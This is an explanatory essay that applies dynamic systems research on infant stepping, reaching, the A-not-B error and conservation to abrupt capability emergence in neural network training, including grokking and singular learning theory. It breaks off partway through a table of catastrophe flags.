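# What dynamic systems research on child development suggests about how capabilities emerge during neural network training

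## Dynamic systems ideas about development, and what they would have to explain in training

The dynamic systems approach to child development treats behaviour and its development as the result of many interacting parts, none of which contains a plan for the whole. It entered developmental psychology in the 1980s from physics, mathematics and the study of movement. Psychologists have since used it to explain how infants begin to reach and walk and how children begin to reason in new ways. Artificial neural networks also gain abilities during training, some of them abruptly after long periods without visible progress. Researchers describe these episodes with terms that developmental scientists already used, such as "phase transition", "attractor", "stage" and "critical period". These terms help explain training only if they refer to things researchers can measure in it.

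### Development without a plan

Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, psychologists at Indiana University, gave the approach its best-known form. Their *Development as a dynamic system* describes development as the product of many decentralised, local interactions in real time. They wanted to explain where new behaviour comes from, since a newborn has nothing that looks like walking or talking. Older theories placed the source in the genes, the environment or a mixture of the two. Thelen and Smith object in *Dynamic Systems Theories* that all these answers assume the form already exists, and that they need some further agent to decide which instructions to follow and when. They propose self-organisation instead, in which order arises from the interaction of parts without instructions. They compare it to a mountain stream, where ripples and whirlpools persist for days although nothing in the water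 or the stream bed encodes them.

Thelen and Smith argue that all levels of the child, from molecules to culture, act on one another continuously, and that development consists of processes nested inside one another. Neurons fire within milliseconds, a reaction takes hundreds of milliseconds, a skill takes hours or months of practice, and development takes weeks to years. Thelen and Smith treat action, learning and development as one process, though psychologists had usually studied them separately. They do so because the state of the child at each moment is the starting point for the next, so the small changes left by each act accumulate into development.

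### The basic terms, from a horse's gaits

Thelen and Bates (2003), in *Connectionism and dynamic systems*, give the gaits of a horse as a classic example. As the horse speeds up, it shifts from a walk to a trot and then to a gallop. Most increases in speed don't change the gait, but at certain critical speeds it changes suddenly, with no intermediate pattern.

A complete description of a moving horse would list every muscle, joint and nerve, but the relative timing of the legs is enough to distinguish a walk from a trot. A single measurement that identifies which regime a system is in is called an *order parameter*, or in Thelen and Smith's phrase a collective variable. Each gait is an *attractor*, a pattern the system returns to after a small disturbance, as when a trotting horse stumbles and resumes its trot. Speed is the *control parameter*, a quantity whose gradual change can alter which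 attractors the system has. Speed does not specify the pattern of a trot, and Thelen and Smith warn that a control parameter does not control anything in the everyday sense. A *bifurcation* is a qualitative change in the system's attractors, as when a slight increase in speed at the critical point makes the walk unstable.

*Stability* is a matter of degree. Thelen and Smith picture a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys, where a deep valley is a stable attractor and a shallow one is easy to leave. They list several ways to measure the depth: how often the system is in a given state, how fast it returns after a push, and how much it fluctuates when undisturbed. Near a bifurcation the valley flattens, so the system fluctuates more and takes longer to return, an effect called *critical slowing down*.

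J. A. Scott Kelso and colleagues found these signs in adults who moved their two index fingers rhythmically. Participants began by bending one finger while straightening the other, then sped up. Most of them involuntarily switched to bending and straightening both fingers together. The relative timing of the fingers varied little until just before the switch, then varied a great deal, then settled again. The closer participants were to the switch, the harder it was for them to recover from a small tug. This is among the strongest evidence for a bifurcation in behaviour, because the experimenters controlled the speed, which was the control parameter, and could see the old pattern weaken before it disappeared. The evidence covers adults over minutes, though, so Thelen took a further step in extending the idea to infants over months.

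A horse would show *hysteresis* if, while slowing down, it kept trotting at speeds where it had walked while speeding up.

Thelen and Smith use *phase transition* for any switch of this kind, such as when a walker drops to all fours because a hill has become too steep. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, uses the physicists' narrower meaning, a change in large-scale behaviour that becomes sharp in a suitable limit. For a physical material, that limit is a growing number of particles. A steep curve at one size does not show a phase transition, since the curve may belong to a *crossover*, a fast change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. We cannot test whether a change of gait becomes sharper in ever larger horses, so "bifurcation" is the more accurate word for it.

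### Several theories under one name

In *Dynamical and Connectionist Approaches to Development*, Thomas, McClelland and colleagues divide the dynamic approach into three lines of work, partly by the timescales they cover. Researchers in the different lines disagree about whether development contains real jumps.

Thelen, Smith and their collaborators worked mainly on movement and on behaviour that unfolds within seconds. Their central idea is *soft assembly*, in which a child forms a behaviour on the spot from whatever parts and conditions are present. Their standard example is crawling, which they conclude is a temporary attractor for a body strong enough to hold itself on hands and knees but without the balance to walk, rather than a fixed stage on the way to walking. Some infants shuffle on their bottoms, and some never crawl at all. One lagging part, the *rate-limiting component*, can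 hold back a skill whose other parts are ready, and a change that isn't specific to stepping, such as a gain in leg fat, can make infant stepping disappear. On this view, patterns of behaviour strengthen and fade as a child develops, and the underlying causes are gradual.

Paul van Geert adapted growth equations from ecology to language and cognition. He treats abilities as "growers" that support or compete with one another. The simplest version is the logistic equation,

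dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K),

where x is the level of a skill, r its growth rate and K its ceiling. If x starts at one ten-thousandth of the ceiling, it needs about 7/r units of time to reach a tenth of the ceiling and only about 4.4/r more to climb from a tenth to nine tenths. A coarse test would show nothing for a long while and then a leap. But r and K stay constant, and the equation has the same attractor, x = K, from beginning to end. Sudden-looking progress therefore needs no bifurcation, which matters for anyone who reads one off a training curve.

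Han van der Maas, Peter Molenaar and others in the Amsterdam group made the strongest claim about discontinuity. They modelled Jean Piaget's stages of children's reasoning with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden changes under smoothly varying causes. In their models, when a child moves from one way of reasoning to another, one attractor disappears and the child's reasoning shifts to a different one. The theory predicts observable signs of such a change, called catastrophe flags, so researchers can test the claim using criteria that smooth growth should not meet.

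Marc Lewis extended the disagreement to Thelen's own work in *Self-organizing brains don't develop gradually* (2001). He noted that Thelen and colleagues described development as gradual because it is based on real-time interactions among many components, yet their new model of infant reaching depended on one parameter, the cooperativity of neurons. Lewis argued that this parameter should change discontinuously, because higher cooperativity brings new skills and new skills speed up the growth of neural connections. He added that research on the cortex finds discontinuous and possibly stage-like growth in connectivity.

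Thelen could accept sudden changes in behaviour and keep gradual causes, as in the horse example. Lewis's feedback loop is harder to fit into her account. A rider can set a horse's speed from outside, but nobody sets an infant's neural cooperativity that way. It depends on the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so the control parameter cannot be cleanly separated from what it changes. Neural networks present the same difficulty, because their most promising control parameters are often products of training.

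Spencer's later commentary, *Making Sense of Developmental Dynamics*, describes the dynamic systems approach as mainstream. Spencer credits van Geert with a distinction between complicated and complex systems that most of the approach's adherents share. A researcher can understand each part of a complicated system in isolation, but the parts of a complex system are coupled, so isolating one destroys the thing under study.

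### What happens when a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. A language model, for example, takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The *loss* is a single number for how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. *Gradient descent* lowers it in small steps. The computer works out how the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter, and then shifts all of them a little in the direction that reduces it:

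θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ),

where θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope in every direction and η for the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small sample of the data, which adds noise. Engineers save copies of the parameters, or *checkpoints*, along the way, and researchers can test any checkpoint as if it were a finished network. No developmental psychologist has had anything comparable: a stored copy of a child at every age, available for repeated experiments.

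Loss usually falls fairly smoothly, but it averages over very different kinds of prediction. When Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by type of example, they found abrupt gains on particular skills that the smooth average curves had hidden (reported in Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

*Grokking* is a striking case of delayed and sudden progress. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks that learned small arithmetic-like tasks. A typical task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed prime. The network trains on some of the possible pairs, and the researchers keep the rest for testing. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly gets close to perfect while accuracy on the test pairs stays low, because the network has memorised the answers without learning the rule. Training continues, usually with a regulariser that penalises large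 parameters. Test accuracy hardly changes for a long time, then jumps.

Grokking happens during the training of one network. Much of the literature on "emergent abilities" instead concerns abilities that larger models have and small models lack. Each point on a chart of these abilities is a different finished network, so the chart can't show whether a single system recovers from a disturbance as it develops. The closest match to a study that follows one child is a study that follows one training run, and *capability emergence* here means the appearance of an ability during such a run.

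### The case for carrying the ideas over

Long before grokking was reported, Thelen and Elizabeth Bates, a psychologist of language, concluded that connectionists and dynamic systems researchers held the same theory and differed only somewhat in their methods and aims. Bates was a connectionist, and connectionists modelled the mind with small neural networks that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. Thelen and Bates argued that neural networks are inherently nonlinear dynamical systems. Both groups held that small differences in starting conditions can matter, that gradual change in some quantity can lead to sudden transformation, and that the endpoint of development is not present at the outset in either the learner or the environment.

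They also listed differences, which they regarded as matters of emphasis. Thelen's side had stressed the body and observable behaviour, and before 1994 had said little about mental representations. Connectionists studied the representations that form in a network's hidden layers and mostly left the body out.

The mathematical part of this claim is true. Spencer describes a dynamic systems model as a rule for how a system changes over time, and the gradient descent equation is such a rule. But this is a weak similarity, since a pendulum and the logistic equation also qualify. Thelen and Bates, who said that neither of them had ever programmed a computer or run a simulation, compared the frameworks' general assumptions and did not derive results about learning in one from results in the other.

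Thomas and colleagues offer firmer support. They attribute much of the disagreement between the two camps to different simplifications in their models, and note that the models converged when both camps worked on the same problem, the A-not-B error. In this error, an infant keeps reaching to an old hiding place after watching a toy go into a new one. Models from both camps settled into attractors and explained the error as a competition between earlier experience and the latest event. But those attractors are states of activity that form within a single trial, so they are not evidence that a network's parameters move towards an attractor over a whole training run.

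Training a language model on a fixed body of text also lacks a kind of feedback found in child development. Spencer emphasises that children seek out their own experiences, and describes a word-learning model in which identical copies became strong or weak learners only because each had looked at different things. A language model's outputs do not affect which text it trains on next. Reinforcement learning, where the network learns from the results of its own actions, comes closer to the child's situation.

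Within machine learning, *developmental interpretability* makes this connection by studying networks through how they form. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its central claim is that many properties that are hard to analyse in a fixed checkpoint become understandable through the process that produced them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a paper on learning theory, points out that interpretability research has mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain and has left open how and why those mechanisms form.

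The founders of developmental interpretability argued in 2023 that phase transitions occur during training and are comparatively easy to detect. They suggested that these transitions may follow the same patterns in different networks, much as the organs of one mouse match those of another. An account of all the transitions in a run might then reveal the structure of the finished network. They assumed that enough of what a network knows arises through phase transitions to organise the research around them, though not all of it. They compared their programme to embryology and acknowledged a debt to René Thom, the mathematician who created catastrophe theory. The Amsterdam group used the same theory to study stages in children's development, so the two fields share mathematics here as well as vocabulary.

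For transitions in learning they relied on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. It considers every possible setting of the parameters at once and asks which region is most probable given the data. Each region has a free energy of approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, L the loss in that region and λ the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), a measure of how many parameter directions the data pin down. The region with the lowest F dominates. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and an LLC lower by 10. The simple solution dominates until n reaches about 9,100, and beyond that the complex one takes over. The change in n is gradual and the change in the dominant region is abrupt.

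In this theory, n is a genuine control parameter. But the theory is weak as an account of training because n counts examples in a calculation over all possible networks, whereas a training run changes one network step by step. The founders knew this and remarked that in physics a single particle has no phase transition. They conjectured that the two processes correspond, reasoning that the shape of the loss landscape governs both.

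### A test for borrowed concepts

The training step corresponds to time, not to a control parameter. In Thelen and Smith's picture of development, the valleys in the landscape deepen and disappear as the child grows. By contrast, a network's loss landscape keeps its shape if the data, the loss function and the step size stay fixed, and the network moves across it. Performance can then improve suddenly without a bifurcation because of the path the network takes. For instance, the network may slow down near a *saddle*, a flat point that is not a minimum, and speed up once it has left.

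A concept from child development explains something about training only if its user can name the variable that describes the network's state and the control parameter that changes its behaviour, and can make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly requires a "phase transition" to have a measurable order parameter and a change that sharpens as width, data or computing power grows. The order parameter should preferably not be the score that needs explaining. If only test accuracy jumps, the jump may be an artifact of the benchmark. An internal measure that changes before accuracy does is better evidence that something changed in the network.

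Prediction alone is not enough either. Biderman and colleagues call for forecasts of what a network will do, made before training ends and ideally before it starts, but they point out that a curve fitted to past runs can forecast well without explaining anything. For the main terms, the test requires the following.

| Concept | What a researcher must name in training | A result that would count against it |
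|---|---|---|
| Attractor | A pattern in the parameters or in the activity, and a small disturbance | The network does not return to the pattern |
| Bifurcation | A quantity that experimenters can set, such as the mix of data | Gradual changes in it bring only gradual changes in the outcome |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery time at successive values of that quantity | Recovery takes no longer as the switch approaches |
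| Hysteresis | The same quantity, moved up and then down | The switch happens at the same value both ways |
| Phase transition | An order parameter and a measure of size | The change stays equally smooth as size grows |

Much of the work on grokking falls short of this. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) criticises existing studies for typically using isolated observables to frame grokking as a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) uses a stricter protocol. It varies the size of the system, measures the network's internal representations and tries to rule out a smooth crossover before identifying the kind of transition, since delayed generalisation and abrupt reorganisation are not enough to identify it.

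*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) names the weight norm, the overall size of the network's parameters, as a control parameter and measures its causal effect on how long grokking takes. This is an advance on analogy because the predicted delay could have turned out wrong. But the weight norm may not qualify as a control parameter. A quantity can change how long a transition takes without changing which attractors exist, and the learning process itself alters the weight norm, as it does neural cooperativity in Lewis's objection.

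## Experiments on infant movement and reaching

Spencer, Clearfield and colleagues recount in *Moving Toward a Grand Theory of Development* (2006) how Thelen came to her general theory through work on stepping, then on reaching and the body's role in thought. The evidence for the approach includes finger experiments on adults, in which researchers tested predictions from a mathematical model. In most of the infant experiments, researchers had no model and instead changed a suspected cause and watched what happened to the behaviour.

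### The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model

Kelso's finger experiment has a simple order parameter, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when both fingers bend and straighten together (in-phase), and π, or half a cycle, when one bends while the other straightens (anti-phase). The physicist Hermann Haken worked with Kelso and Bunz on a model of the switch between the two, which they published in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements* (1985). The model describes the patterns as valleys in a landscape,

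V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ,

where a and b are positive numbers. The relative phase always moves downhill:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

The a term on its own has a single valley, at φ = 0. The b term has valleys at both 0 and π, so the anti-phase pattern can be stable only if b is large enough compared with a. To find out how large, suppose that a small disturbance ε pushes the fingers away from anti-phase, so that φ = π + ε. For small ε, sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ is about 2ε, which gives

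dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b) ε.

The disturbance dies away if b/a is above 1/4 and grows if b/a is below 1/4. At φ = 0 the same calculation gives −(a + 4b) ε, so the in-phase pattern is stable at every speed.

Moving faster lowers b/a. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, describe a more detailed version of the model in which each finger is an oscillator and b is proportional to the square of the size of the movement, which shrinks as people speed up. The landscape also explains the hysteresis in the experiment. When people who have switched to the in-phase pattern slow down again, the anti-phase valley reappears, but they are already in the deeper valley and stay there.

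Some of this agreement is by design. *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips*, a mathematical introduction to the model, lists the experimental results that Haken, Kelso and Bunz set out to reproduce, including that only two patterns are stable and that the switch at a critical speed is abrupt. Fuchs and Kelso accept that a model has little value if it only reproduces what its makers built into it, so they put more weight on what else follows from it.

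The model predicts that coordination becomes less stable just before the switch. The time a disturbance takes to die away is proportional to 1/(4b − a), so with a fixed at 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.3 makes recovery five times slower. If random disturbances stay equally strong, the variance of φ also rises about fivefold, so its standard deviation more than doubles. Experimenters found both effects. They also found that people sometimes switch before the critical speed, as the model predicts, because a random disturbance can carry them over the low hill that remains. Slow recovery, large fluctuations and hysteresis are among the catastrophe flags that the Amsterdam group later looked for in children's reasoning.

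Other experiments tested the theory on details that the original experiment had not supplied. Kelso, Scholz and Schoner (1988), in *Dynamics governs switching among pattern*, measured how long the switch itself takes, and both the times and their distribution closely matched the theory. An arm and a leg have different natural rhythms, so for them the equation gains a constant term that tilts the landscape. The tilt should move the stable patterns away from 0 and π and make people switch in one direction more often than the other. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments confirmed these effects. Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) recorded the brain's electrical activity while people moved between the beats of a rhythm until they slipped into moving on the beat. Before the switch, fluctuations increased in both the brain recordings and the movements.

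The terms "attractor" and "bifurcation" have a precise use in the finger experiments because the experimenters could hold the speed of movement fixed, test stability, and repeat the test at other speeds. Researchers who only watch a network improve during a training run do not hold any variable fixed in this way.

The model does not, however, explain how people acquire the two patterns. Zanone and Kelso (1992) addressed part of that question in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning* by studying how practice changes a person's attractors.

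### Newborn stepping and the weight of the legs

A newborn held upright with its feet on a table will often lift its legs alternately, as though walking. The stepping disappears at around two months and usually comes back only when the child starts to walk, towards the end of the first year. *Extended Skill Learning* describes this pattern as a long-standing puzzle. The traditional explanation was that stepping is a primitive reflex that the maturing cortex suppresses.

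Thelen and Donna Fisher doubted that the cortex suppressed stepping, because infants who no longer stepped when upright still made much the same movements when kicking on their backs. If the cortex had suppressed the movement, it should have done so in both positions. They also noticed that infants put on fat quickly in these months without gaining muscle to match. Lifting a leg takes more strength when upright, so heavier legs could stop infants from stepping without affecting their kicking.

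Thelen, Fisher and Robyn Ridley-Johnson tested the idea by changing the load on infants' legs. The infants stepped less when weights were attached to their legs, and more when their legs were lowered into water, which carries some of the weight. Within one session, the weights imitated the effect of months of growth and the water reversed it.

The result makes it hard to argue that the cortex alone makes stepping disappear, since putting a leg in water doesn't change how mature the brain is. But weight is only one influence. Thelen, Fisher and colleagues (1982), in *Effects of body build and arousal on newborn infant stepping*, observed that newborns stepped more when they were more aroused. According to *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants*, which accepts the leg-weight account, fat makes stepping disappear only in infants who have not practised it. Stepping therefore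 probably depends on how strong the legs are for their weight, which practice can change.

The weight and water tests do not establish Thelen and Smith's claim that the loss of stepping is a qualitative shift with body fat as its control parameter. Infants would also step less with added weight if stepping declined smoothly as load increased, with no critical value. To show a bifurcation, the experimenters would have needed to test a series of loads and measure stability at each one, much as Kelso did with movement frequency.

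Thelen's recordings of muscle activity in kicking infants support a different part of the theory, the claim that patterns organise themselves. As the leg bent, infants activated both the muscles that bend it and those that straighten it. The leg then straightened because bent muscle springs back. Thelen and Fisher had expected the two sets of muscles to take turns. The regular rhythm of a kick is therefore more ordered than the nerve signals, which is what Thelen and Smith mean by self-organisation.

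### Treadmill stepping and rate-limiting components

Between about 3 and 8 months, most infants don't step when an adult holds them upright. When Thelen held infants of this age over a small motorised treadmill, they made well-coordinated alternating steps that resembled later walking. They stepped faster when the belt ran faster, and they still alternated their legs when each foot was on a separate belt running at a different speed.

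Thelen and Bates argue that a fixed reflex could not adjust in this way, and that the stepping came from the infant and the treadmill together. The experiment also shows how to look for a rate-limiting component by supplying one missing part from outside and seeing whether the rest of the skill appears. Here the moving belt was enough, so the infants must already have been able to alternate their legs months before they could walk.

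The component that limits a skill can change with age. Thelen and Smith suggest that the weight and composition of the legs matter most at 2 months, but that balance is the limiting factor by 12 months. Thelen and Beverly Ulrich found that infants' treadmill stepping improved along with changes in overall muscle tone. The researchers did not alter muscle tone, so this finding is a correlation and is weaker evidence than the treadmill result itself.

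Later studies extended the method to younger infants and to treatment. According to *Can Optic Flow Further Stimulate Treadmill-Elicited Stepping in Newborns?*, three-day-old infants took more forward steps on a moving belt than on a still one, and more at 17.2 centimetres per second than at 23.4. The same article reports that treadmill training helps infants with motor delays walk independently sooner, which is evidence of an effect over months of development and not only during a laboratory session. But training could strengthen the legs, improve balance and change the nervous system at the same time, so earlier walking does not show which of these had limited the infant.

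The treadmill studies also do not show that the nervous system contributes little to walking. *Complexity of modular neuromuscular control increases and variability decreases during human locomotor development* reports that muscle control became more complex and less variable between birth and preschool age. *The Role of Walking Experience in the Emergence of Gait Harmony* cites earlier work in which two of the four basic muscle patterns of mature walking were already present in supported newborn stepping. These findings are compatible with Thelen's claim that the brain has no special priority among the causes of walking.

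Researchers can use the idea of a rate-limiting component without the mathematics of attractors, as long as a skill has several necessary parts and an experimenter can supply one of them. This makes it one of the easier ideas to carry over to neural networks, where a network may already have an ability that a test fails to bring out.

### Four infants learning to reach

The stepping experiments covered single sessions. To follow a skill as it formed, Thelen and her colleagues observed four infants, Nathan, Gabriel, Justin and Hannah, every week from 3 to 30 weeks of age and every two weeks for the rest of the first year. They offered the infants toys and recorded the hand's path, the forces at the joints and muscle activity. Their order parameters were how straight the hand's path was and how often the hand sped up and slowed down along it.

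Of four infants learning to reach, Nathan first reached for a toy at 12 weeks, while Hannah and Justin did not until 20 weeks. Nathan and Gabriel had been making large, forceful arm movements and had to damp them. Hannah and Justin moved more slowly and had to produce enough force to hold an arm out against gravity. All four reached well by the end of their first year, though they had solved different problems.

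In three of the infants, reaching began to improve, then became less straight and less smooth for a time. Nathan, Justin and Hannah later shifted fairly abruptly to steadier reaching, and statistical tests confirmed the shifts, while Gabriel improved more gradually. Earlier studies, which compared averages for groups of infants at widely spaced ages, had reported steady improvement.

Thelen and Smith conclude that movement speed acted as a control parameter, since the infants reached less well in periods when they moved fast. This is physically plausible because a fast-moving arm generates larger forces between its segments and is harder to control. But no one manipulated the infants' speed. An infant with poor control might fling its arm faster, or some third change might affect both speed and control. Thelen and Smith acknowledge that they do not know why the infants sped up and slowed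 down. The study records in detail how a skill forms, but with four infants and no intervention on speed, it cannot show what caused the changes. Learning curves from a few training runs have the same weakness.

### The A-not-B error and the dynamic field model

In Piaget's version of the A-not-B task, an infant of 8 to 10 months finds a toy several times under a cover at location A. The infant then sees the toy hidden at B and, after a short delay, reaches to A. Infants older than 12 months usually reach to B. Piaget concluded that the younger infants did not yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions.

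Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explained the error without referring to a concept of objects. Their dynamic field model represents the infant's plan to reach as a level of activation u at each possible location x. Models of this type usually have the form

τ ∂u/∂t = −u + h + S(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′,t)) dx′.

The term −u makes activation decay, and τ sets how quickly activation changes. The resting level to which activation returns is h, and S is the total input from outside and from memory. In the last term, active points boost their close neighbours and suppress points further away, so activation can concentrate at one location. The infant reaches to a location when activation there crosses a threshold.

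A session runs as follows in the model:

1. Before anything is hidden, the two covers produce some activation at both A and B.
2. The experimenter hides the toy at A. This adds a strong but brief input there, activation at A crosses the threshold, and the infant reaches to A.
3. The reach leaves a memory trace at A, which becomes part of the input on the next trial. Each further reach to A adds to the trace.
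4. The experimenter hides the toy at B. Activation at B rises sharply, but the cue fades during the delay while the memory of A persists. If the delay is long enough, activation at A wins and the infant reaches there.

A simplified calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose the cue at B starts at a strength of 10 and halves every second, while the memory at A stays at 3. After one second the cue is at 5 and still wins. After two seconds it has fallen to 2.5, and the infant reaches to A. If extra trials had raised the memory to 6, A would already win after one second. (The full model is less simple, because points in the field affect one another.)

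Infants search correctly if they can reach immediately after the toy is hidden. Thelen and Smith report that experimenters can also make the error appear or disappear by changing the number of earlier reaches to A, or by making the covers or the hiding more eye-catching. Infants make the error even when nothing is hidden, so it can't always come from failing to understand hidden objects. If the experimenter draws attention to an object at A several times and then to one at B, both in plain view, infants still reach back to A.

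Changes to the infant's body had the most surprising effects. In one experiment, infants sat during the A trials and then stood, with support, for the B trial. Infants of 8 and 10 months searched correctly, like 12-month-olds. In another, infants wore wrist weights during either the A trials or the B trial, but not both, and the error again disappeared. Standing up is very unlikely to have taught the infants anything about objects. Thelen and Smith infer that the memory of earlier reaches includes how the body felt, so the memory has less influence when the body feels different.

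The same habit can mislead older children. John Spencer and colleagues hid toys in a sandbox, which has no covers to mark the hiding places. After many trials at A, two-year-olds watched the experimenter bury a toy at B, waited 10 seconds, and then went back to dig at A.

The modellers raise the resting level h to represent the improvement between 10 and 12 months. When h is low, activation at B depends on the cue and fades with it, but when h is higher, neighbouring points at B can keep one another active after the cue has gone. A small rise in h past a critical value can therefore change what the infant does, and in the model this is a true bifurcation. Dineva and Schöner (2017) use the same distinction in a later model, which treats the task as a decision between two reaches. In that model, stronger input creates a peak of activation that stabilises itself.

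But nothing in the model makes the parameter h rise. Thelen and Smith suggest that infants' memory for places improves because they begin to crawl, handle objects more skilfully or practise the task. These are reasonable guesses about why h rises, but the equation does not include any of them.

### Objections to the field model

*Looking closely at infants*, a critical commentary on the 2001 article, argues that the procedure Thelen's group used differs from the real A-not-B task in several ways, so a model of one need not explain the other. This objection is reasonable for the experiments in which nothing was hidden, but weaker for the posture experiment, which did include hiding a toy at B, according to Thelen and Smith.

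The commentary also argues that Thelen's group too easily dismissed the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain involved in planning and in holding back habitual responses. Thelen and Smith's general answer is that body, brain and task affect one another, so no single level is the ultimate cause. Even so, growth in the prefrontal cortex could explain most of the improvement between 10 and 12 months. The field model is compatible with this explanation, because it is not tied to any brain region and prefrontal growth might be what raises h.

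Researchers disagree more deeply about what infants know when they make the error. Clearfield and Diedrich (2006) describe infants of 8 to 10 months who look at the second object and then reach for the first. According to the commentary, both infants and adults can intend one thing and do another. Thelen and Smith hold that knowing takes place in the act itself and cannot be separated from memory, attention and movement, so they reject the idea that the infant knows where the toy is and merely fails to control its arm. The experiments show that memory, attention and movement all affect the reach, but they don't show that nothing else is involved. It is also hard to explain why an infant looks at one object while reaching for the other with a model that has a single field of activation.

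In *An embodied theory in search of a body*, Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001) question how far the model is "embodied", given its aims. The field represents locations but not an arm, posture or weight. To explain the posture and wrist-weight results, a modeller also has to assume that a change in the body weakens the memory of earlier reaches. This assumption is plausible, but the basic equation does not produce it, so the most striking results support a claim about memory that has to be added to the model. Munakata had also built a rival network model in which older infants succeed because their memory of the hiding event sustains itself better. Thelen and Smith regard this as close to their own account, so the error by itself gives little reason to prefer one model over the other.

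### From a single session to months of growth

In her part of the article with Bates, Thelen observes that taking a step and growing up both involve changes of form over time, and concludes that the principles of action also apply to development. But processes that share principles need not follow the same equations. The finger model describes how a person moves between two existing patterns in seconds, and it could be entirely correct even if development over months followed a different law.

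Experiments that change infants' experience over weeks come closer to the longer timescale. Infants who see a toy inside a transparent box usually reach straight for it and hit the plastic, even when the box has an opening at the side. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave 8-month-olds either transparent or opaque containers to play with at home. At 9 months, the infants who had played with transparent containers quickly found the opening, while the others did not.

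Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith ran a similar test on speech. For a few weeks while their vocabulary is growing fast, toddlers misname familiar things, such as calling a cat a duck. The researchers gave 17-month-olds extra practice with one set of names. When their vocabularies began to grow quickly, the children made more errors on other words they knew, but not on the practised ones. In both experiments, a particular experience changed development, as a change in training data might change a network's development, but neither experiment measured an attractor or located a critical value.

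Here the approach is also most open to the charge that it often uses its vocabulary in place of a model. Thelen conceded much of this about her own early work. She recalled that in the early 1980s no one could see how to apply Kelso's mathematics to infants, whose behaviour was variable and hard to control in an experiment. She argued that the ideas still helped her make sense of her findings and design new experiments. The leg-weight and treadmill studies support her defence, since other researchers had looked for the cause of stepping in the brain and had not thought to test the legs. But an idea can lead to useful experiments without being a true explanation. Researchers can state the leg-weight hypothesis without the term "control parameter", and the results support it equally well.

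Field models answer this criticism for behaviour that lasts seconds. In a commentary, Spencer, who develops these models, reports that brain recordings have confirmed several of their predictions about how populations of neurons behave. He also calls for everyone who studies development to learn some of the mathematics, and says the next step is to test longer-term and longitudinal predictions.

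## Testing for sudden stage changes in children's reasoning

Experimenters can't set how far a child's thinking has developed the way Kelso could set the speed of a finger movement. This made it hard to test Piaget's claim that children's reasoning changes in stages, and psychologists also disagreed about what would count as a sudden change. In *Stagewise cognitive development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) offered a common set of criteria from catastrophe theory and applied them to *conservation*, the understanding that the amount of something stays the same when its shape changes.

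In the best-known conservation task, a child sees two identical glasses with equal amounts of water. The experimenter pours the water from one into a narrower glass, where it stands higher, and asks whether the amounts are still the same. Children of four to six usually say the narrow glass has more. They choose the higher column so regularly that they score below chance, so they aren't guessing. Older children say the amounts are equal. A child therefore moves from one rule to another, and researchers disagree about whether there is any stable way of reasoning in between.

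### The cusp model

Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, describe the change with the *cusp*, the simplest model in catastrophe theory that produces sudden jumps in both directions. It is a landscape of hills and valleys,

V(X) = X⁴/4 − aX²/2 − bX,

where X is the child's level of conservation, and a and b are control parameters (unrelated to the a and b of the finger model). The child's reasoning settles where the slope of the landscape is zero:

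X³ − aX − b = 0.

Such a point is a stable valley if the curvature there, 3X² − a, is positive, and an unstable hilltop if it is negative.

Suppose a = 3. When b = 0, the equation has solutions at X = −1.73, 0 and 1.73. The outer two are valleys and the middle one is a hilltop. A child who starts in the lower valley stays there as b rises toward 2, and the valley moves only a little, to X = −1.53 at b = 1. At b = 2 the equation becomes (X + 1)²(X − 2) = 0. The lower valley merges with the hilltop at X = −1 and vanishes, so the child jumps to X = 2. If b then falls, the child stays in the upper valley until b = −2, where that valley vanishes at X = 1 and the child drops to X = −2. For any b between −2 and 2 there are two stable states, and the child's history determines which one the child is in.

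The size of this overlap depends on a. Its edges lie where 27b² = 4a³, so at a = 0.75 the two states coexist only for b between −0.25 and 0.25, and at a = 0 the overlap disappears. If a is negative, each value of b has exactly one stable state, but the curve can still be very steep. With a = −0.1, X rises ten times as fast as b around b = 0, which would look like a jump on a coarse graph. However, every value on the way up is stable, and X follows the same path back down.

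Van der Maas returned to this distinction in a later textbook chapter, the Santa Fe Institute's *Transitions in complex systems*. He points out that a fast acceleration and a true jump can look identical in a series of measurements, because a system that jumps still needs time to settle into its new state. To tell them apart, he suggests imagining that someone freezes the control parameter halfway through the change. If the change is smooth, X stays at its intermediate value, but in the cusp it continues to the new state because nothing in between is stable. Researchers could run this test on a neural network by holding the control parameter fixed while training continues. Stopping the training wouldn't work, because the network's parameters would then stay still in either case.

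### The eight catastrophe flags

Researchers cannot stop a child's development partway through a change, so van der Maas and Molenaar relied on eight catastrophe flags, which are signs of a sudden transition that Robert Gilmore had derived from catastrophe theory. They also judged which flags were unique to the cusp model among the models of conservation they compared.

| Flag | What researchers would observe | Unique to the cusp? |
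|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A score moves from one state to another after a tiny change in a or b | No |
| Bimodality | The scores of many children cluster around two values | No |
| Inaccessibility | Children do not stay at the values in between | Yes |
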